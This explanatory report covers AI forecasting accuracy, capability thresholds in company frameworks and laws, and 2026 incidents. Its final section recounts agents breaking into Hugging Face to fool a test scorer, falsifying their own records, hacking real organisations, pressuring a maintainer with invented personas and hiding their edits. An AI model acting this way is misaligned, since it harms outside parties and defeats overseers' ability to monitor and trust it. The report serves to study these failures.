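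Amodei's prediction was too early, but less far off than Hinton's or Musk's. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, though Anthropic is not a typical company. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were generally only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have judged the timing well.

### Forecasts of economic effects

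METR's 2025 trial of AI tools with experienced programmers also tested forecasts of how much time the tools would save. The 16 programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and the economists and AI experts METR asked expected nearly 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

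METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, and by early 2026 it thought programmers probably were working faster with AI. It could not say how much faster, because many of them had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which left an unrepresentative sample. The first trial is therefore poor evidence about present tools, though it is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own productivity.

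Most forecasters predicted that AI would have little effect on the overall economy by now, and they have been right. Todd, who shared that view, sees no large effect on GDP or employment. But forecasts of AI's commercial success were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

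*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collected estimates for 2030 from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI but annual American GDP growth of only 2.5%, compared with about 2% in standard forecasts. That is far below the economists' threshold for transformative AI. These forecasts are consistent with the view that AI can do much more than it is currently used for, but they can't be checked until 2030.

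### Which questions people choose

The conclusion depends partly on how the questions are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger sets out to grade "the loudest public predictions", and by September 2026 it had counted four of the five settled predictions as misses. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so grading them will usually make AI look overhyped. Benchmark tournaments have the opposite bias, because their organisers like tests that current systems fail, and a forecast of 12.7% can be too high by at most 12.7 points but too low by as many as 87.

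Surveys conducted in advance are a partial remedy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews one such survey, which asked people to forecast a range of developments in 2025. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Flaws in the test may partly explain even that result. In early 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of which models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. If those checks rejected every correct solution, a system that had not already seen the problems could score no more than about 84%, below what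 both the survey and *AI 2027* had predicted. However, the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised their scores. FrontierMath had serious faults too, and Epoch AI's corrected edition of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

These flaws make individual misses hard to interpret, but they don't explain the overall pattern. AI exceeded the forecasts on tests from several makers, on the Olympiad, and on revenue, which doesn't depend on a benchmark.

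### Early arrival and danger

If a dangerous ability arrives earlier than expected, people have less time to prepare for it. Suppose a government had planned safeguards for when AI could solve a third of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. If it had relied on the expert panel, it would have aimed to have them ready by the end of 2030, about five years too late. An early arrival can therefore turn a manageable hazard into one that passes the test of scale and speed.

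These forecasting errors also weaken reassurances that depend on long timelines. In 2024, RAND found no compelling evidence that AI could take over within 30 years. That was a reasonable summary of the evidence at the time, but experts have since been off by several years in forecasts that looked only five years ahead. Planners have good reason to allow for earlier dates as well as later ones.

None of this shows that the abilities are harmful. A system can win a gold medal in mathematics, or exceed every forecast, without opening a new pathway to harm or defeating an existing defence. The people who predicted progress best are also not necessarily the best judges of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of existential risk and found almost no correlation. With so few questions, this can't rule out a weak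 link, but it gives no reason to trust either the most worried or the calmest forecasters more.

AI researchers have become more worried as their forecast dates have moved earlier. Portfolio reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. This is a change of opinion about an event with no precedent, so we can't use a Brier score to judge whether the newer estimate is better.

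In Steinhardt's first contest, AI improved at mathematics much faster than forecasters expected, but more slowly than expected at recognising images altered to fool it. The second result attracted the least attention of any in the contest, though it bears most directly on danger. It comes from one test of image recognition in 2022, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. But if AI agents follow the same pattern, companies will have reason to give them important work before the agents can withstand people who try to trick them.

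## Which capabilities would mark a new category of risk?

AI companies have to decide which abilities would be dangerous before anyone has seen the harm. They record these decisions as capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds come closest to a test for new hazards, because OpenAI tries to separate abilities that make existing dangers worse from those that create unprecedented ones.

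### High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of capability based on the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of such harm, while one with "Critical" capability brings a real chance of a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to such harm with no close parallel in the past. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), draws very nearly the same distinction as the pathway test, saying that High capability could amplify existing pathways to harm and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones.

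OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas. It requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because someone could steal it, or it could escape its developers' control, before release.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological one from start to finish without people |
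| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, which OpenAI would also infer from a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

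(The last threshold implies research at five times its 2024 speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which uses a slightly later baseline, was about twofold.)

### The five criteria and what they leave out

OpenAI tracks an ability in this way only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the ability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
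3. *Severe.* The harm could reach the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new.* People could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the process has begun.

OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" if people could not previously achieve it at that scale, with that type of attacker or for that cost. This is a much weaker requirement than a new kind of hazard. Suppose that in 2021 a gang needed twenty specialists and $5 million to shut down the hospitals of a whole region, and that AI lets one amateur do it for $5,000. Patients would suffer in the same way, but the outcome would be net new because the attacker and the cost are different. The criterion is therefore close to marginal risk, and much of what Narayanan and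 Kapoor consider familiar could meet it. Only the definition of Critical requires a new pathway.

The fixed date is sensible because, if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, many small increases could add up to a large one without any model looking much more dangerous than its predecessor. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm the release, publicly admit the change to its requirements, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer.

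Abilities that don't meet all five criteria can go into a second group, the research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting formal levels. The five research categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI put nuclear weapons in this group because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and a company can't fully study the danger. The other four mostly concern AI systems that act without direction or work against the people who control them.

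The danger Carlsmith describes, an agent that plans around its overseers, is the strongest candidate for a new pathway, but OpenAI leaves most of it off the tracked list because the theory and the tests are immature. OpenAI does also require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked area. Still, the list depends partly on what people can measure, and the UN's hazard profiles had a similar limitation.

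Slow harms also fit the criteria poorly. Gradual disempowerment might become irremediable, but nobody has a test for it, and it could happen without killing anyone. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025, saying that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of the solutions must come from society as a whole.

In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company said it would rewrite its safety rules. It does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. The delay matters because OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had tightened its controls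 on Astra by then and may have meant this to satisfy the rule, but the 2025 framework doesn't define a Critical standard that an outsider could check the controls against.

### Where other companies draw the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also distinguishes help with existing chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones, and treats help with novel weapons as the higher threshold. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between High and Critical in biology.

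Google DeepMind uses "critical" differently from OpenAI. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no countermeasures. A model can reach one by giving attackers with modest resources enough extra help with a known type of weapon, which OpenAI would class as High. A DeepMind model at a critical level and an OpenAI model at the Critical level may therefore have very different capabilities, and readers can learn little from a headline that uses the word without naming the company's scale. DeepMind also has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from its framework.

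### The legal tests

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the models. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

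The words "specific to" tie the risk to the most capable models, but the harm itself need not be new. An old harm can qualify if those models spread it widely enough. The definition also moves with the frontier, so a model that falls behind its rivals may no longer be covered even though it is just as dangerous as before.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

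California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct, which do not include manipulation. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

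These definitions set very different thresholds for harm. An AI-driven attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be a catastrophe under California law. But it would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the damage would be one two-hundredth of that in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains how it complies with both sets of rules. The framework covers the four risks in the EU code and adopts California's figures, though it mentions only fatalities where the statute also counts serious injuries. It sets three tiers for each of three areas. For weapons and cyberattacks, the second and third tiers repeat OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. Both the code and the California law leave developers to set and publish exact levels of ability, so for now the legal thresholds for these abilities are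 largely the companies' own.

The third area is loss of control. At the second tier, a model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of test. At the third tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and avoids detection well enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement, and has not yet set tiers for manipulation.

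The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into three groups by how they arise. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. "Systemic" risks are the effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The EU code uses "systemic" in almost the opposite sense, to include weapons but not jobs. The report's groups are useful for deciding who should respond, but they don't separate old hazards from new ones. Malfunctions, for example, include both a chatbot's wrong answer and a system that escapes human control.

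### Cyberattacks

OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

Much of the best independent evidence on such abilities comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated computer networks and lets AI agents attack them. One simulated attack on a company's network has 32 steps, from first contact to complete takeover. AISI estimated that it would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

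The network had no active defenders, however, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. This is a large gap, because OpenAI's Critical threshold is about hardened systems.

AISI later tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier the target trusts. Nobody had asked the model to attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task.

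The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could mean that Astra was better at such attacks, that it was more willing to try them, or both. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns only ability. A model that could break into anything would therefore be Critical even if it did so only on request. A less skilful model that attacked strangers without being told to might not be, though its behaviour would be the less familiar danger.

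### Biological weapons

The best experimental evidence on novices is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of biology tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference of about one person.

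The trial is only mildly reassuring about those models. With so few successes in either group, it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success or greatly raised it. Models have improved a great deal since then, and no comparable trial of the 2026 models appears to have been published.

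OpenAI defines its High threshold by comparing AI with the tools available in 2021, but the trial's control group had the internet of 2025. If ordinary search tools improved over those years, the trial would understate how much AI helps by OpenAI's measure. The Critical threshold concerns whether AI could help an *expert* create a *novel* threat, which a trial with novices can't show.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are consistent because help can be significant without reaching the threshold, but they show that many capabilities below the highest threshold are also dangerous. Outsiders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's judgement, because publishing the most convincing tests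 could help people who want to develop such weapons.

A novel pathogen would still harm people by infecting them, which is a fairly familiar pathway. The best reason to put it in a distinct category is that existing vaccines, diagnostic tests and immunity might not work against it.

### Persuasion

AI has arguably gone furthest beyond human experts in persuasion, for which OpenAI has no threshold. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from AISI and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

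The donations make this stronger evidence than a questionnaire would, because people gave something up to act on what they had heard. But the study only shows that AI can persuade people who have agreed to talk to it. An AI system trying to persuade voters would first have to get their attention, and rival campaigns could use AI too, so it remains unclear whether AI could win an election.

Persuasion at this level probably meets some of OpenAI's criteria. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that it is measurable. It is also net new in OpenAI's sense, because a single operator could hold more conversations than any organisation could have staffed in 2021. It less clearly meets the last criterion, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Severe harm is also harder to trace. If a million people each become slightly more hostile to vaccination, some may die as a result, but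 nobody could identify which conversations led to those deaths.

These are good reasons to doubt that testing a model before release will settle the matter, but weaker reasons to leave persuasion off a list of severe dangers. The EU and DeepMind have both included it. Advertisers, preachers and con artists have long used persuasion, so the case for treating it as a distinct category of risk depends on scale.

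### Autonomous replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers, pay for them and resist shutdown would be harder to recall than any earlier product. OpenAI has made this set of abilities a research category and intends to track it formally once the threat is better understood.

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) breaks the ability to self-replicate into parts and tests them in 20 groups of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had that chance in 9 groups. AISI concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, though they were improving quickly. They still struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably.

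Success at least once in ten attempts is a generous standard. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An agent evading human control might not get ten attempts, and it would have to complete the parts in sequence. With five parts and a 50% chance at each, it would complete the whole series about 3% of the time.

AISI reported in December 2025 that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Since then, the time horizons that METR measures have grown more than fourfold, so these results probably understate what the newest models can do. But the results come from controlled tests, and a model that can replicate itself may have no tendency to do so.

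Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but they can't earn money, rent a server or make a new plan when an administrator finds them. A model that did these things to preserve itself would be a much stronger candidate for a new pathway than a model that found software flaws for a human attacker.

### Perplexity as a common threshold

Each of these thresholds covers only a danger that someone has anticipated. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that would also apply to abilities nobody has predicted. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, included it in a wider proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*.

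Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they give a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the right ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

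Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for "pretraining", the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The percentages below are those scores converted to the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
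|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

He expects further transformative abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. He says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027.

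Altman and Brockman add two principles. The first is to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold, starting with whether people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other tests.

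### Doubts about the measure

Measuring perplexity would not have detected one of the largest recent advances. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet models improved enormously in that time, mainly because developers taught them to reason at length after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that this kind of reasoning does not lower perplexity. A company that had reached an agreed perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without breaking it.

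Comparing different companies' models is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8, and another divides it into 200 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both have a total of 200 for the passage (250 × 0.8 and 200 × 1.0), so they predicted it equally well, even though the first has a lower score per token. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead, which would solve this problem. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's test data and method of dividing text. That puts it close to the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

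Few others could make the same comparison, since the test data is OpenAI's internal code. A model that predicts this code well also may not predict ordinary English equally well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of the measurement method.

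It is also uncertain how much a given improvement means, because text is partly unpredictable and nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. A model that goes from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable uncertainty if that minimum is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects scores to improve more slowly as models approach the minimum, and each small gain to bring a larger increase in ability.

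The worst problem with using perplexity as a safety limit is that nobody can say which score is dangerous. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says no one predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess. Perplexity would therefore be a poor definition of danger, but it would be a reasonable trigger for extra testing. Unlike tests of particular abilities, it can show that a model has changed a great deal before anybody knows what the model can do. It also reflects more efficient training, which a limit on computing power, such as the figure in the EU Act, would miss.

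### Who would enforce the limits

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki had not specified the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman named monitorability as the subject of the first test but did not specify the rest. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they gave governments no specific role and set no penalty for a company that broke the agreement.

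OpenAI once gave a more definite answer in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which said the world would probably need an international authority, like the one for atomic energy, that could inspect AI systems and require audits above a certain level of capability or computing power. It also raised the idea of limiting how much capabilities could grow each year.

Amodei wants a law. He published his proposals on the same day as Altman and Brockman, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

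- Companies would have to assess risks when they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government bodies or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next one.
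- The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a given level of ability without the matching safety and security.

The last principle resembles OpenAI's second, but with the power to enforce it. Unlike a capability threshold, the waiting period limits the speed of development however capable the models are. Even if AI cut the rest of the development time to nothing, a 90-day wait between generations would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. That gives its researchers some time to examine a new model but would hardly slow a runaway process. Any waiting period also needs a rule for when a model is "much more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

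Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to at least January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), safety experts object that his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Congressman Greg Casar wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. A ban would still face the problem of thresholds, because someone would have to decide which systems were too powerful.

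### What a Critical label is evidence of

OpenAI calls a model Critical when it judges that the model's abilities have passed a threshold it set in advance. An internal group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the label weaker evidence of what a model can do.

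OpenAI has little obvious reason to apply a Critical label lightly, because the label restricts what it can sell and gives regulators a reason to intervene. But the label also advertises the model's power, which is the pattern Bender complains about. AISI's results support the view that Astra is unusually capable, though they don't show that it met OpenAI's threshold for Critical, because the published simulations don't reproduce many real, hardened systems.

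Even if Astra did meet the threshold, that wouldn't show a new pathway to harm, because OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber model doesn't require one. A Critical model differs from a High one in that it attacks harder targets, finds more serious flaws and needs less help. A criminal who used such a model to shut down a power station would cause a familiar kind of harm. OpenAI's general description of Critical, which refers to a "qualitatively new threat vector", sets a stricter standard than its cyber threshold.

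The case for a distinct category is stronger on the other two tests. Attackers have had few unknown flaws to exploit in well-protected software because few people have the skill and time to find them, and defenders have relied on that scarcity. Suppose a software company can fix 20 serious flaws a month. If attackers find 5 a month, it keeps up. If a model helps them find 200, the number of unfixed flaws grows by 180 every month, even though each flaw is ordinary. The advantage shifts to the company if it gets the model first and uses it to find and fix the flaws before anyone else can. Whether a Critical cyber model creates a distinct risk therefore depends on who has access to it and how quickly defenders act, and a test of the model alone can't measure either.

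The thresholds in biology and self-improvement are also defined more by failed defences and speed than by unfamiliar pathways to harm. A model with no goals of its own could cross all three Critical thresholds. An unfamiliar pathway would come from an agent that evaded its monitors or copied itself to avoid being switched off, and OpenAI has only exploratory tiers and research categories for that. An agent could start behaving this way at a skill level well below Critical.

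## What the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to pass a test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AISI found smaller cases in their own tests. Until then, the debate over whether AI agents would act against their developers' wishes had relied mostly on theory and simulations. There are now real cases, but people still disagree, mainly over whether to blame the agents or the lack of precautions around them.

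### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well AI can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, a virtual computer with no access to the internet or to other agents. OpenAI also left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public models.

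Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw involved could not be used to break in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these unsolved tasks as any other task.

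The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes the service |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, which erases the messages, and agents set up a new message board |
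| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI receives an alert, traces the attack to its agents and says so publicly |

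OpenAI learned that it was responsible almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found out that they had already been revoked.

The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. A single agent did much of the organising, giving out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

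The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and got credentials for the company's internal messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### What the agents were after

An obvious guess is that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) described the attack that way in July, and OpenAI also considers the search for solutions online a primary cause. METR concluded that most of the agents had a stranger motive, which was to find out how the automatic scorer worked:

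1. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task.
2. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw.
3. An agent with an impossible task could not pass that check honestly, so hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records of their own work.
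4. Some of them thought Hugging Face's systems might contain clues about the scorer, and others joined in.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated because Hugging Face was an unrelated company, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few called the attack unethical and left.

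Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their attempts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer. More than 7% of the transcripts contained some false output, but all the examples the investigators saw were small tests that were easy to notice.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that AI agents did much of the reading. METR says these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says it disclosed any important removals. The agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the company's safeguards worked. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents under investigation were trying to do, but it provides much less evidence about whether better precautions would have stopped them.

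### Cases at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, in one case as early as April. The models' task was to find a secret on another machine in a fictional scenario, but someone had left the test connected to the internet. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.

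Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring it adds for customers. An agent that attacks a real company after mistaking it for a fictional target is dangerous, but it is more or less doing what its developers asked. The Anthropic cases are therefore mainly evidence of badly configured tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more worrying case. In late July, AISI set agents a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

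| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the models is less clear than it looks in the table. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

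In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

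In some runs, AISI had mistakenly led the agents to think the challenge had no legitimate solution. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September, OpenAI disclosed six further instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

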